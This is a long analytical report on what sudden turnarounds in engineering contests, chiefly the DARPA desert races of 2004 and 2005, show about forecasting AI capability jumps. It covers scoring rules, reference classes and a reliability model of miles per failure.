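# What sudden turnarounds in engineering competitions reveal about forecasting AI capability jumps

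## What counts as a turnaround and as a forecast of one

On 13 March 2004, fifteen driverless vehicles started the *Grand Challenge*, a desert race with a $1 million prize run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. None finished. Nineteen months later, on 8 October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course.

Several other public contests in engineering and science have gone the same way, including some in predicting the shapes of proteins, trials of humanoid robots and, recently, a number of tests for AI systems. They interest people who forecast AI because the earlier results alone gave little reason to expect the success. Whether someone could have predicted the success and its year from other evidence is a harder question, and asking it properly requires a few definitions.

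In this report, a turnaround is a change in a contest's results from little or no success to clear success within a few years, however the technology improved. Each contest has a pass/fail threshold that an entry must meet to succeed, such as finishing a course or winning a gold medal. The threshold usually has an underlying measure, a graded quantity such as the miles a vehicle drives before it fails.

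Suppose a yearly contest asks robots to climb a staircase of 20 steps. The best robot climbs 3 steps in the first year, then 8, 12, 15 and finally 20. Someone who knows only whether any robot reached the top each year would see four years of failure and then a breakthrough, even though the best result improved by three to five steps every year, including the last.

Organisers choose the threshold for success, and they could have chosen another. DARPA's desert races required a team to pass qualification tests and then finish within ten hours (DARPA, 2014). According to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*, four of the five finishers in 2005 took less than seven and a half hours, and the winner took 6 hours and 53 minutes. If the limit had been six and a half hours, no team would have met it, and the 2005 race would have counted as a second failure.

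### What "forecastable" can mean

Someone who predicted in 2004 that a driverless car would one day cross a desert was right, but risked little by saying so. Predicting when something will happen is much harder. In the staircase contest, the best robot gained an average of four steps a year over the first four contests. At that rate, it would reach 19 steps in the fifth, one short of the top. From that record, a sensible forecaster would have been fairly sure of a success within two or three years, but close to undecided about whether it would come in the fifth contest.

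It also matters who held the evidence. If the organisers publish the step counts, any outsider can make that calculation, but if the only good evidence is a team's practice log, only the team could have forecast its success. Calling such a turnaround "predictable" afterwards is misleading unless we add that only the team could have predicted it. Forecasts of AI have the same problem. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, note that AI companies keep private many of the most informative signs that AI is speeding up AI research, such as how many experiments AI agents run and how much of the code they write.

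A stated probability also differs from a hunch. A forecaster who says that success next year is "a serious possibility" can claim to have been right whatever happens. In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates used the same phrase to describe the chance of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia within the year. A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked what odds the office had in mind. Sherman Kent, the Yale historian who helped to run the office, retold the conversation in *Words of Estimative Probability*. Kent had meant about 65%. When he asked members of the Board of National Estimates how they read the phrase, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%, according to a passage by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin quoted in *How likely is “likely”?* (Collins, 2018).

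### How to score a probability

Once a forecast carries a number, anyone can score it against the outcome. The usual tool is the Brier score, which a US Weather Bureau meteorologist, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed for forecasts of rain. Take the stated probability *p*, let the outcome *o* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, square the difference, and average over all *n* forecasts:

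Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. In this modern form, which *AIA Forecaster* (2025) sets out, 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who says 50% every time gets 0.25. (Brier added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his own scale runs to 2 and his figures come out twice as large.)

Here is how three people might have done if, before every contest, each had given a probability that some robot would reach the top of the staircase.

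| Year | Best climb | Result | Says 20% every year | Says it will never happen | Counts the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | fail | 20% | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 8 | fail | 20% | 0% | 5% |
| 3 | 12 | fail | 20% | 0% | 5% |
| 4 | 15 | fail | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 5 | 20 | success | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| Brier score | | | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The person who always says 20% incurs a penalty of 0.04 for each failure (0.2 squared) and 0.64 for the success (0.8 squared), which averages to 0.16. The sceptic is exactly right four times out of five but still does worse, because the penalty for the fifth year is a full point. The step counter has the lowest average penalty by a wide margin, despite having said only 50% in the year of the success. Someone writing about it later could easily describe the step counter as having failed to see the breakthrough coming.

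Brier wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed, and squaring the error achieves this. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is 20% but can state any number *q*. The expected penalty is 0.2(1 − *q*)² + 0.8*q*², which equals (*q* − 0.2)² + 0.16, so it is smallest only when *q* is 0.2. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) and most of the literature call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Kolassa points out in *The Brier score and its decomposition* that a score built on the unsquared difference would reward extreme answers. The same forecaster would then expect a penalty of 0.32 for saying 20% and only 0.20 for saying "never".

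Forecast scores need a baseline. Brier used a forecaster who can't tell which days are more likely to have rain, and so does best by repeating the long-run frequency of rain. In his worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. Repeating 30% each time would have scored 0.42 on his scale, while the actual forecasts scored 0.19. The equivalent baseline in the staircase contest is a person who says 20% every year, but that person has an unfair advantage, because nobody could have known beforehand that the record would be one success in five.

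A single turnaround is also weak evidence of anybody's forecasting skill. According to *Foresight Arena* (2026), the general public scored 0.121 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about world events, while superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments, scored 0.096 (lower is better). By the same paper's calculations, even 50 rounds of questions give only marginal statistical power to separate forecasters at around that level. Someone who gave the 2005 race a 20% chance of success may therefore have been a better forecaster than someone who gave it 90%.

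### Where the number comes from

A forecaster with no special knowledge of the technology can start from a reference class, the set of past cases judged similar to the present one, and use its base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in that set. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) traces the method to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who thought that neglecting this kind of information was perhaps the major source of error in forecasting. Choosing the class is difficult, and *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) says it "involves both art and science". The forecast of a turnaround depends mostly on this choice. If the class is the contest's own past editions, the base rate of success is zero until somebody wins. If it is all technical prizes that ran more than once, the rate is different, and someone has to count the cases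 to find it. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* concedes that forecasts from past cases can miss outcomes that have no precedent at all, and a contest's first success never has a precedent in that contest.

Trend extrapolation means continuing the past rate of change of a measure, as the step counter did. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) cite chess as the prime example in *Forecasting AI Progress*. In a 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onward, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. The method's weakness, as Sarma and colleagues say, is that it assumes continuity and cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

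A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before the official result does, such as a qualifying score or the success rate in a team's test log. If a robot reaches the top step in a third of its practice runs the month before the contest, anyone who has seen the log can forecast the result better from that rate than from any trend line.

A forecaster who draws a reference class from memory will think turnarounds are more common than they are. This is a selection effect, the distortion that arises when people remember and study only the striking cases. Most people who write about prizes know the desert race, but prizes that nobody ever won get far less attention.

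### Three sources of a sudden result

Progress may really have sped up. If the robots had climbed 3, 4, 5, 6 and then 20 steps in successive years, both their ability and the list of winners would have changed suddenly in the last year. Extrapolation would have given 7 steps, and only someone who knew about a new motor or had seen the practice runs would have predicted more.

Alternatively, progress was steady and happened to cross the line that year, as in the original example. The success then looks sudden only because it was measured against a threshold. Only an outsider with the step counts could have predicted its date to within a year or so.

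An apparent turnaround can also come from a change in the contest. If the organisers cut the staircase to 15 steps after the fourth year, last year's robot would pass without any improvement, and a forecaster could predict this from the new rules. The 2005 desert course was ten miles shorter than the 2004 course and ran over different ground, so this explanation needs checking even in the most famous case. Making a contest harder can also make real progress look like stagnation. DARPA, for example, made the final round harder after teams did well in its robot trials of December 2013.

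Telling these sources apart requires the underlying measure over several years and the rules for each year, and often one or the other is missing. The sources can also combine, and some cases are hard to classify. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how language models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, where one might have expected gradual improvement as the models grew. They call this an emergent capability, meaning a sudden jump in a specific ability while overall performance improves steadily, and they report that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. But this jump came from a change in prompting, so it looks at least as much like a changed contest as like faster progress.

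### Why AI forecasters look at contests

Nobody can yet score the AI forecasts that people most want. Sarma and colleagues point out that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, has not arrived, so no forecast of it has come true or false. People also disagree about what would count. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median dates for two similar-sounding milestones were 69 years apart, with 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

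Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that a useful forecasting target should be objective and unambiguous to judge, likely to occur in the near term, and informative about progress that decision makers care about. Contests do well on the first two criteria. Their rules and dates are published in advance and their results are public, so a forecaster cannot redefine success afterwards. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, and contests that recur every year or two fit that interval well.

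Contests do less well on the third count, since a robot that climbs a contest's staircase may still be useless in a house. The fixed date also has a drawback, because a contest can record success only on the day it takes place. If it runs every two years, a team may have had a winning entry ready for most of that time. The recorded date is therefore the latest at which the ability can have arrived, and the true date may be much earlier.

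## The desert races of 2004 and 2005

Engineers had been building driverless vehicles for almost twenty years when DARPA held its first race. In December 1986 Ernst Dickmanns, a professor of aerospace technology at Germany's University of the Bundeswehr, fitted a Mercedes van with video cameras and early Intel processors, and it followed a curving test track at 20 miles per hour with nobody driving. According to *Say Hello to Stanley*, a Wired profile of the team that won in 2005, this test set off a decade of work in Europe and the United States. Most groups wrote rules that told the computer what to do about each kind of object, such as lane markings, trees and boulders. The computers were too slow to apply all the rules, and nobody could write enough rules to cover real streets.

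In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, had a computer learn to drive from a human driver. He recorded himself driving a Humvee, and within minutes the software could steer it along Pittsburgh's interstates at 55 mph. Then it reached a bridge and swerved. After weeks of analysis, Pomerleau found that every road he had trained it on had grass beside it, and the software had been using the grass to stay in position.

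In 1996, Dickmanns forecast that computers fast enough for real-world autonomous driving would take "more than one decade" to arrive at the usual rate of improvement in chips. He was extrapolating the trend in computing power. That meant some time after 2006, a little later than the first desert success, though Dickmanns had in mind ordinary driving among other traffic, which is a much harder problem. Research money dried up in the meantime.

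Scientific American reported that by 2002 the US military had paid for more than a decade of research on unmanned vehicles and had only a few slow, clumsy prototypes. Congress had set a goal that a third of operational ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015, and had given DARPA the power to award cash prizes. In a report to Congress, DARPA (2006) explained that a prize could attract people from outside the research community, and that a race would test whole vehicles at realistic speeds, whereas earlier research had often dealt with single components. Anthony Tether, the agency's director, announced the race in February 2003. He later said that it didn't matter to DARPA whether anybody completed the first course. According to Route Fifty's *Robot racers*, the agency mainly wanted more people thinking about navigation software.

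### March 2004

The course ran 142 miles from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. DARPA counts 15 starters, but two withdrew just before the start, according to Scientific American's *Robots Come Up Short in the Grand Challenge*. The Washington Times (2004) reported that eight vehicles failed to reach the one-mile mark. One ran about 20 yards and sideswiped a concrete bunker. Another sped down the straight, jumped into the bushes and flipped over.

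The favourite was Sandstorm, a Humvee from Carnegie Mellon's Red Team, whose leader, William "Red" Whittaker, had worked on self-driving vehicles since the 1980s. In the hours before the start, 14 of the team's "route editors" went over the course metre by metre on satellite images and terrain models. Nine minutes into the race, Sandstorm knocked down the fence posts on both sides of a gate. It also lost its front fender and the sensors there, leaving it little more than GPS to steer by. After 7.4 miles, on a mountain switchback, its left wheels went over the gravel bank at the edge of the trail. It got stuck on its underside and spun its wheels until the rubber caught fire.

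A dune buggy by engineers from the Israeli defence contractor Elbit got stuck in an embankment at 6.7 miles. The top two teams both suspected that their software's reliance on GPS had caused their failures. The third-best vehicle was a pickup truck by the brothers David and Bruce Hall, who used only a pair of video cameras to sense the terrain. Professional roboticists had doubted that it would get far. After six miles it reached a fork in the trail and headed between the two paths. It stopped against a football-sized rock because its software had no rule for pressing the accelerator harder. A fourth vehicle stalled on a steep hill at 5.2 miles, unable to open its throttle.

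These were ordinary faults, even though the result looked like a complete failure. The two leading vehicles may have shared one, their reliance on GPS, and the others stopped for various reasons. None of these faults suggests that the teams were waiting for a particular invention.

### What changed before October 2005

In June 2004, DARPA announced a second race and doubled the prize to $2 million. Applications rose from 106 to 195, and 160 of the teams were new.

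Stanford University was one of the newcomers. Sebastian Thrun, the new head of its artificial intelligence laboratory, had followed the 2004 race online and thought the result was humiliating for robotics. He formed a team in July 2004. Volkswagen supplied diesel Touaregs, and the team named its car Stanley. DARPA had told competitors that a standard four-wheel-drive pickup could physically drive the entire course. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) write in *Stanley* that this helped persuade them to treat the race as a software problem.

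The rules also made driving much easier. Two hours before the start, each team received a computer file listing 2,935 points along the route, the width of the permitted corridor and the speed limits. A vehicle still had to find the drivable surface inside the corridor, avoid obstacles and choose a safe speed, but it didn't have to plan its own route to the finish. Officials stopped the slower vehicle whenever one robot overtook another, so the vehicles didn't have to deal with moving traffic either.

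Carnegie Mellon again emphasized preparation and entered two vehicles, Sandstorm and a newer Hummer called H1ghlander. The team sent a truck with laser scanners into the desert for 28 days to map the likely race area, but the map overlapped with only 2% of the actual course. Testing probably helped the team more. Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues (2006) report in *A Robust Approach to High-Speed Navigation for Unrehearsed Desert Terrain* that the robots drove more than 3,500 kilometres of desert trails before they finished the race.

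### How Stanley drove

Stanley had five laser scanners on its roof, tilted at different angles so their beams met the ground at different distances ahead. Software combined GPS, motion sensors and wheel speeds to estimate the car's position and tilt 100 times a second, and used the estimate to turn each laser reading into a point in space. It then divided the ground into a grid and labelled each cell. It marked a cell as an obstacle if two nearby points differed in height by more than a threshold, such as 15 centimetres, as drivable if the cell held readings but no such pair, and as unknown if it held no readings.

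This simple rule worked badly. An error of half a degree in the car's estimated tilt makes a point 30 metres ahead appear about 26 centimetres too high or too low, so a bump could make the map show an obstacle on flat road. On the team's reference data, the rule marked 12.6% of drivable ground as obstacle.

The team noticed that the false heights followed a pattern. They were small when the two readings came close together in time and large when they came further apart, because the error in the estimated tilt drifts as the car moves. The improved software therefore treated the height difference between two points as uncertain. It assumed a normal distribution whose variance grew in proportion to the time between the readings, and marked an obstacle only if

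P(|*Z*₁ − *Z*₂| > *δ*) > *α*

Here *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ are the heights of the two points, *δ* is the critical height difference and *α* is the probability threshold the software used for marking an obstacle.

The software tuned these settings using data from a person driving over clear ground. It labelled everything the car had crossed as drivable and a strip on either side as obstacle. It then adjusted one setting at a time and kept each change that made the map agree better with the labels. On separate test data, the share of drivable ground wrongly marked as obstacle fell from 12.6% to 0.002%. The share of ground beside the road marked as obstacle fell only from 22.6% to 22.0%, so the improvement did not come from ignoring obstacles in general.

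The lasers could detect obstacles reliably out to about 22 metres, which was enough for 25 mph. The team thought it would need 35 mph, so it added a colour camera that could cover 70 metres. A desert road's appearance on camera changes with the light, the surface and the dust on the lens, so the software could not rely on a fixed description of "road". It took a patch of ground 10 to 20 metres ahead that the lasers had found clear, located the same patch in the camera image and used its colours as examples of drivable surface. It then searched the rest of the image for similar colours. It repeated this continually, adjusting its stored colours as the light changed and adding new ones when the surface changed. When Stanley drove from pavement onto grass, the software adapted in less than a second.

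Colours can change on flat ground, so the team used the camera only to control speed, not to steer. If the image showed no clear road for 40 metres ahead, Stanley slowed to 25 mph, a speed at which the lasers were sufficient.

Another part of the software could lower the speed further after a jolt. The team had found that the jolt from a bump grows roughly in proportion to speed. When a jolt exceeded a set limit, the software slowed the car enough to bring the next similar jolt down to that limit, then let the speed rise again slowly. The rule couldn't prevent the first jolt, but ruts tend to come in groups, and Stanley met the later ones at a lower speed. The team used recordings of a human driver to set both the limit and how quickly the speed recovered.

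Thrun and colleagues call steering towards the middle of the road one of the most beneficial parts of the system. Rocks, brush and fence posts mostly lie along the edges of desert roads, so a car in the middle avoids most of them without having to detect them. The software estimated both edges from the laser map, smoothed the estimates so that a single bush had little effect, and favoured paths near the midpoint. Ten times a second it compared possible paths, from gentle shifts to sharp swerves, and picked the best. A simple formula turned that path into an angle for the front wheels:

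steering angle = *ψ* + arctan(*kx*/*u*)

The first term, *ψ*, is the direction of the path relative to the car, so a car already on the path steers parallel to it. The second term turns the wheels back towards the path, more sharply for a larger sideways error *x* at a given speed *u*. The constant *k* sets how strongly the car corrects this error.

Much of this was not new. Thrun and colleagues say that the software broadly follows common practice in the field, and Pomerleau had trained a vehicle on human driving fourteen years earlier. The camera method was more original, but no team needed it to finish the race. Stanley's team estimated that the vehicle would have taken about 7 hours and 5 minutes without the camera, so it might have lost to Sandstorm but would still have finished well inside the ten-hour limit.

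### Testing, and who could see the results

From December 2004 to late July 2005 the Stanford team worked in monthly cycles, with three weeks of development followed by a week of tests in the Mojave. The team then moved to Arizona and tested full time. A safety driver could take over at any moment. The computers recorded all the data, so programmers could run new software on recordings of old failures.

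The team's main measure was the average distance between failures serious enough that a driver had to step in. This distance rose from about one mile in December 2004 to 20 miles in July 2005, and the team drove its last 418 miles before the qualifying round without such a failure. Outsiders saw only parts of this record. The next section covers what these figures implied for a 132-mile race.

| Date | Result | What outsiders could learn at the time |
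|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2004 | Stanley drives the first 8.5 miles of the 2004 course | Stanford announced "positive results" and open technical issues, but no distance |
| May 2005 | DARPA staff test vehicles at 118 sites | Carnegie Mellon published Sandstorm's times; Stanford said the visit went smoothly |
| 4 July 2005 | Sandstorm drives 200 miles in seven hours on a race track | The distance, time and place, from a press release |
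| 16 July 2005 | Stanley covers the 2004 course except for public roads, with six failures | A blog had the approximate distance four days later, but no failure count |
| By late September 2005 | Stanley drives 418 miles without a failure, including 200 in a single run | Nothing on the team's news page |
| 28 September to 5 October 2005 | 23 of 43 teams finish at least one qualifying run | Stanford posted its results during the week, and CNN covered them |

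The December entry comes from the Stanford Racing Team's news page. A reader of that page could not have known that a team less than five months old had just beaten the 2004 race's best distance on the same course.

The July reports were more informative but hard to interpret. *Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm Robot Makes Unprecedented 200-Mile Autonomous Run*, from the university, gave the details openly, and Live Science's *Robotic Hummer Sets Speed and Distance Records* repeated them for a wider audience. But Sandstorm had driven 131 laps of a 1.5-mile track. The run showed that the computers and the engine could last seven hours, but it revealed very little about whether the robot could cope with unfamiliar trails.

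Stanley's run was on real desert, and jjwiseman (2005), in *July Grand Challenge Runs*, reported Stanford's claim that it had driven all but three miles of the old course. The post left out an important detail. The team's technical paper, which DARPA attached to its report to Congress, lists six failures, any one of which would have ended a real race. An outsider who took the post at face value would have thought that Stanford could already win, but dismissing it as boasting would have meant ignoring the best public evidence of the summer. The blogger also doubted Princeton's claim to have "covered all of last year's course" in a 12-hour test. He suspected that the vehicle had only driven the same distance somewhere else.

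DARPA had data comparing vehicles across the field, which no team had. In May 2005 its staff visited 118 teams and had each vehicle drive a standard course of about 200 metres three times. The agency says the scores correlated well with results in the qualifying round and the race. Teams could publish their own times, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Sandstorm "Aces" Test Trial for $2 Million DARPA Grand Challenge* reports that Sandstorm took about 26 seconds each time. But an outsider without the other teams' times could learn little from that figure.

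The qualifying round at the California Speedway was the best public indicator. Vehicles drove a roughly 2.5-mile course with a narrow gate, a steep hill, obstacles and a 100-foot tunnel that blocked GPS. The first vehicle to try it, from the Colorado team Mojavaton, completed it, and DARPA took this as a sign that the field was far better than in 2004. Five teams finished all three of their runs by DARPA's count. Stanley was the only vehicle to pass every gate and avoid every obstacle each time.

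Caution was still justified. Sandstorm and the Elbit buggy had also been among the best qualifiers in 2004, on a short course at the same speedway, but both went less than eight miles in the desert. Mojavaton itself went only 23 miles in the 2005 race.

### What people expected

In March 2004, Carnegie Mellon University's *Sandstorm Qualifies for $1 Million DARPA Grand Challenge* acknowledged that some experts did not think anyone could complete the course that year, and those experts were right. Scientific American's *Robot Race Backgrounder* says that the success of 2005 surprised veteran roboticists who had predicted, after the first race, that the challenge would remain unmet for years. The article appeared after the 2005 race and names none of them, so we can't tell how many there were, or whether they still believed it in September 2005 after a summer of long test runs.

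At least one amateur expected steady progress. Three days after the 2004 race, Robotic Nation's *Robots are unable to meet DARPA's Grand Challenge* (2004) complained that press coverage had missed "incremental improvement". The blog compared the vehicles to chess computers, which had also kept getting better, and predicted that robots would drive trucks better than people in about 15 years. It was right about the direction when newspapers had only broken axles and barbed wire to report, but its date for trucks was too distant to help forecast the 2005 race.

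Thrun's confidence is clearest in his team's schedule. From the beginning, the team set dated milestones, from one autonomous desert mile on 1 December 2004 to 200 uninterrupted miles on 11 September 2005. It met the first on time and the next two 12 and 10 days late. The full run over the old course came 15 days late and only partly succeeded. The forecasts were remarkably accurate for a research project, although the team also controlled the work it was forecasting.

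About three months before the race, Thrun was in the passenger seat when Stanley, at 35 mph, veered towards a ditch and the safety driver had to grab the wheel. According to the profile *Say Hello to Stanley*, he realised that basic problems remained unsolved, and only after this he and Michael Montemerlo, his lead programmer, reworked how the software judged its sensor data. If the profile has the order right, some of the largest gains came in the last three months, and even the team could not have been sure of them in June.

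At the end of the qualifying round, Tether said that seven and a half miles had seemed quite an achievement in 2004, but now "we will leave that in the dust of the Mojave", as R&D World's *It's Not a Mirage* quotes him. He was right, since all but one of the 23 vehicles in the race went further than seven miles by DARPA's count. But his forecast was cautious for somebody who had seen the whole field, because a best run of 40 miles would also have proved it right.

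Whittaker was far more specific. On the morning of the race he set target times of 6.3 hours for H1ghlander and 7.0 hours for Sandstorm, and his team's software adjusted the planned speeds to match. Sandstorm finished in about 7 hours and 4 minutes, but H1ghlander took nearly an hour longer than planned.

An outsider who had read the July announcements could reasonably have put the chance that at least one vehicle would finish at about even, and higher after the qualifying round. The Stanford team had grounds for much more confidence because its vehicle had already driven 418 clean miles.

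### How much of the improvement was real

Stanley made several mistakes on its winning run. Between miles 22 and 35, its laser data repeatedly stalled for up to about a second, which put phantom obstacles on the map. Four times Stanley swerved sharply to avoid things that weren't there, and once it drove up onto the bank beside the road. The bank was drivable, so Stanley lost only time. Thrun and colleagues suspect that on Beer Bottle Pass, a narrow mountain road with a sheer drop, driving 66 centimetres further to the left would have been fatal in many places. A similar swerve there might well have ended the run. Luck therefore played some part in Stanley's win, but much less in whether any vehicle finished, since four others also reached the end.

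The terrain also came in a different order. The 2004 course became much harder after about five miles, with steep, narrow slopes and a switchback, and its flatter, easier part lay beyond the mountains, which no robot got past. The 2005 course began on a dry lake bed, became harder as it went on and reached Beer Bottle Pass only near the end. Stanford Magazine's *Drivers Not Wanted* (2006) describes only flat ground between the pass and the finish. A vehicle with the same abilities would probably have travelled further in 2005, so the rise in the best distance from 7.4 miles to 132 overstates the improvement.

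The easier start may not explain the success. To finish, a vehicle had to get through the hardest section wherever it came, and the 2005 route had more than 50 turns of at least 90 degrees as well as the pass. The eight vehicles that failed within a mile in 2004 never reached the mountains, so a different order of terrain would not have helped them.

Stanford's tests allow a fairer comparison, because the team drove the 2004 course. The best vehicle in the March 2004 race covered 7.4 miles of it. Stanley covered 8.5 miles that December and nearly the whole course the following July, though a driver had to step in six times. The July figure makes Stanley look somewhat better than it was, because the team had been practising on parts of the course for months, whereas a racing team would have had two hours with the route. The improvement on the same terrain was still large.

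Teams that entered both races improved by very different amounts. Caltech went from 1.3 miles to 8, and the Golem Group from 5.2 to 22. TerraMax, a huge truck from the Oshkosh company, lost its way after 1.2 miles in 2004 but completed all 132 miles in 2005. Officials stopped it at sunset that year, about 80 miles into the course, for the safety of the crew following it. They judged that it still had a chance of finishing within ten hours of driving time, so it spent the night in the desert with its engine running and set off again at sunrise. It averaged 10.2 mph, which works out to almost 13 hours for the course. DARPA lists TerraMax as the fifth finisher, but only four vehicles met the ten-hour limit.

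## How a steady gain in reliability produces a sudden result

In July 2005 Stanley drove about 20 miles, on average, before its safety driver had to step in, twenty times further than in the previous December. But a vehicle that fails every 20 miles on average has only about a 1 in 700 chance of completing a 132-mile race, so anyone who asked only whether Stanley could finish would have seen no progress since December.

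To see where the 1 in 700 comes from, suppose that a vehicle is equally likely to fail on every mile of the course. Let *m* be its miles per failure, the average distance it drives before something ends its run. Now cut a course of *L* miles into *n* short stretches of equal length. The vehicle has a chance of about *L*/(*nm*) of failing on each stretch, so its chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *L*/(*nm*))ⁿ. As the stretches get shorter, this approaches

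chance of finishing = exp(−*L*/*m*)

where exp(*x*) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. With *L* = 132 and *m* = 20, the chance is exp(−6.6), or 0.14%.

Engineers often start with the exponential model when they estimate how long equipment will last. According to NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the US standards agency's handbook of engineering statistics, it is the only lifetime model with a constant failure rate. Under this model, a vehicle that has driven 100 miles is as likely to fail on the next mile as one that has just left the start. Most vehicles also fail before they reach the average distance. A vehicle that averages 132 miles per failure has a 37% chance of finishing a 132-mile course.

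If a task has *n* separate steps and the chance of getting through each one is *p*, the chance of getting through all of them is *p*ⁿ.

| Chance of success at each step | 20 steps in a row | 50 steps | 132 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.5% | 0.0001% |
| 95% | 36% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 98% | 67% | 36% | 7% |
| 99% | 82% | 61% | 27% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 78% | 52% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% | 88% |

In the last column, each step is one mile of the 2005 course. Raising reliability from 95% to 99.5% per mile cuts the failure rate by nine tenths, and it raises an entry's chance of finishing from almost zero to slightly better than even.

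Each time *m* doubles, the chance of finishing rises to the square root of its previous value. A vehicle that improves from 5 miles per failure to 20 is four times as reliable but still almost certain to fail. The next three doublings raise its chance of finishing to 4%, then 19%, then 44%. It needs 57 miles per failure for a 10% chance and 190 for a 50% chance. So a steady improvement to nine or ten times Stanley's July figure would look like years of failure followed by a breakthrough.

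The public result of a race with many entrants changes even faster, because it depends on whether anybody finishes. Suppose 23 equally reliable vehicles start and fail independently of one another. If they average 20 miles per failure, the chance that at least one finishes is 3%. At 40 miles it is 58%, and at 57 miles it is 91%, although each vehicle has only a 10% chance.

By the end of September, Stanley was well past these figures. It had driven 418 miles without a failure, which a vehicle averaging 140 miles per failure would manage only one time in twenty. Even at that average, its chance of finishing the race would have been 39%. At 600 miles per failure, the average that gives an even chance of driving 418 miles without one, it would have been 80%. These estimates may not hold for the race, because 200 of the 418 miles were laps of a test course and Stanley had never seen the race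 route.

### The 2005 field

DARPA published the distance every vehicle covered in 2005 but no failure rates. The estimates below are new calculations from those distances.

Five vehicles drove all 132 miles, including TerraMax, which took too long. The other 18 stopped after between 1 and 81 miles and drove 452 miles in total. Together, the 23 vehicles drove about 1,112 miles and failed 18 times, or about once every 62 miles. If every vehicle had failed at that rate, each would have had a 12% chance of finishing, and we would expect 2.7 finishers.

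That is fairly close for such a simple model, which gives about a one in eight chance of five or more finishers. But the model is much worse at predicting where the other vehicles stopped.

| Where the run ended | Vehicles in 2005 | Expected at one failure per 62 miles |
|---|---|---|
| In the first 30 miles | 14 | 8.8 |
| Between 30 miles and the finish | 4 | 11.4 |
| At the finish | 5 | 2.7 |

More vehicles failed early, and fewer failed in the middle, than if the failure rate had been constant. Over the first 30 miles, the field had one failure for every 35 miles driven by all vehicles combined, and after that one for every 155.

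The most likely reason is that some vehicles were better than others. The weak ones dropped out early, so the strong ones drove most of the later miles. Proschan (2000), in *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, first published in 1963, examined the same pattern in the air conditioning systems of a fleet of jets. The pooled records seemed to show that the systems became less likely to fail over time. When Proschan looked at the planes separately, each had a constant failure rate, but the rates differed.

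In a hypothetical field, 7 vehicles average 300 miles per failure and 16 average 20. Together they would average about 58 miles per failure, close to the real figure, and someone who applied that average to every vehicle would expect 2.3 finishers. The true expectation is 4.5, nearly all from the more reliable group. A forecaster who knows only the average for a mixed field will therefore put the chance of a success too low.

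Direct evidence shows that the differences between vehicles were real and lasting. Both of Carnegie Mellon's entries finished, while Virginia Tech's two stopped at 39 and 44 miles. DARPA also found that results in the qualifying round and the race were highly correlated, and that even the scores its staff gave to five-minute application videos correlated with how far the vehicles later drove.

The road alone doesn't seem to explain why failures were more common in the first 30 miles, because the 2005 course grew harder as it went on and should have made them more common later. NIST notes that joining several constant failure rates can approximate a changing one. Using one failure per 35 miles for the first 30 miles and one per 155 miles for the rest gives 5.1 finishers, but the match with the actual result is weak evidence because both rates come from the same race.

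### The 2004 field

Thirteen vehicles set off in 2004. *Racing Toward Robotics*, a report in the defence magazine SIGNAL, lists eight that got past the starting gate, with distances of 7.4, 6.7, 6, 5.2, 1.3, 1.2, 0.75 and 0.45 miles. The other five never cleared the start area. Nagle (2004) reports in *2004 Grand Challenge postmortem* that the brakes locked on one of these five and another circled the wrong way.

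That makes 13 failures in 29 miles, or one every 2.2 miles. The five failures at the start may not belong in the total, because the constant-rate model suits equipment that is past its early faults. Without them, the rate is one every 3.6 miles. At either rate, the chance of finishing 142 miles was less than one in a quadrillion.

Miles per failure rose from 2.2 to 62 in 19 months, a 28-fold improvement that amounts to doubling about every four months. Each race had so few failures that chance alone makes the doubling time uncertain, from about three months to five. The easier opening miles of the 2005 course add an error that nobody can calculate. Two races also can't show whether the improvement was steady, because a curve of constant doubling will pass through any two points, even if there was a sudden jump between them.

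### A forecast from March 2004

Suppose a forecaster has just seen the 2004 results, knows the formula and wants the odds for a second race in October 2005. She assumes the same 142-mile distance and starts from 2.2 miles per failure. For simplicity, she also guesses correctly that 23 vehicles will start, and treats them as equally good.

She can work out that the field needs about 40 miles per failure, an 18-fold improvement, for an even chance that somebody finishes. This is useful because she can now ask how quickly miles per failure is doubling, which is measurable, instead of asking vaguely whether robots can cross a desert. But she can't get the doubling rate from the 2004 race, so she has to assume one.

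| | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per failure in October 2005 | 20 | 60 |
| Chance that a given vehicle finishes | 0.08% | 9% |
| Chance that at least one of 23 finishes | 2% | 90% |
| When that chance reaches 50% | April 2006 | August 2005 |

The two assumptions put the likely date of the first success only eight months apart. That gap is small if a forecaster only has to name a year or two, but the predicted chance of success in a race on a fixed day is 2% under one assumption and 90% under the other.

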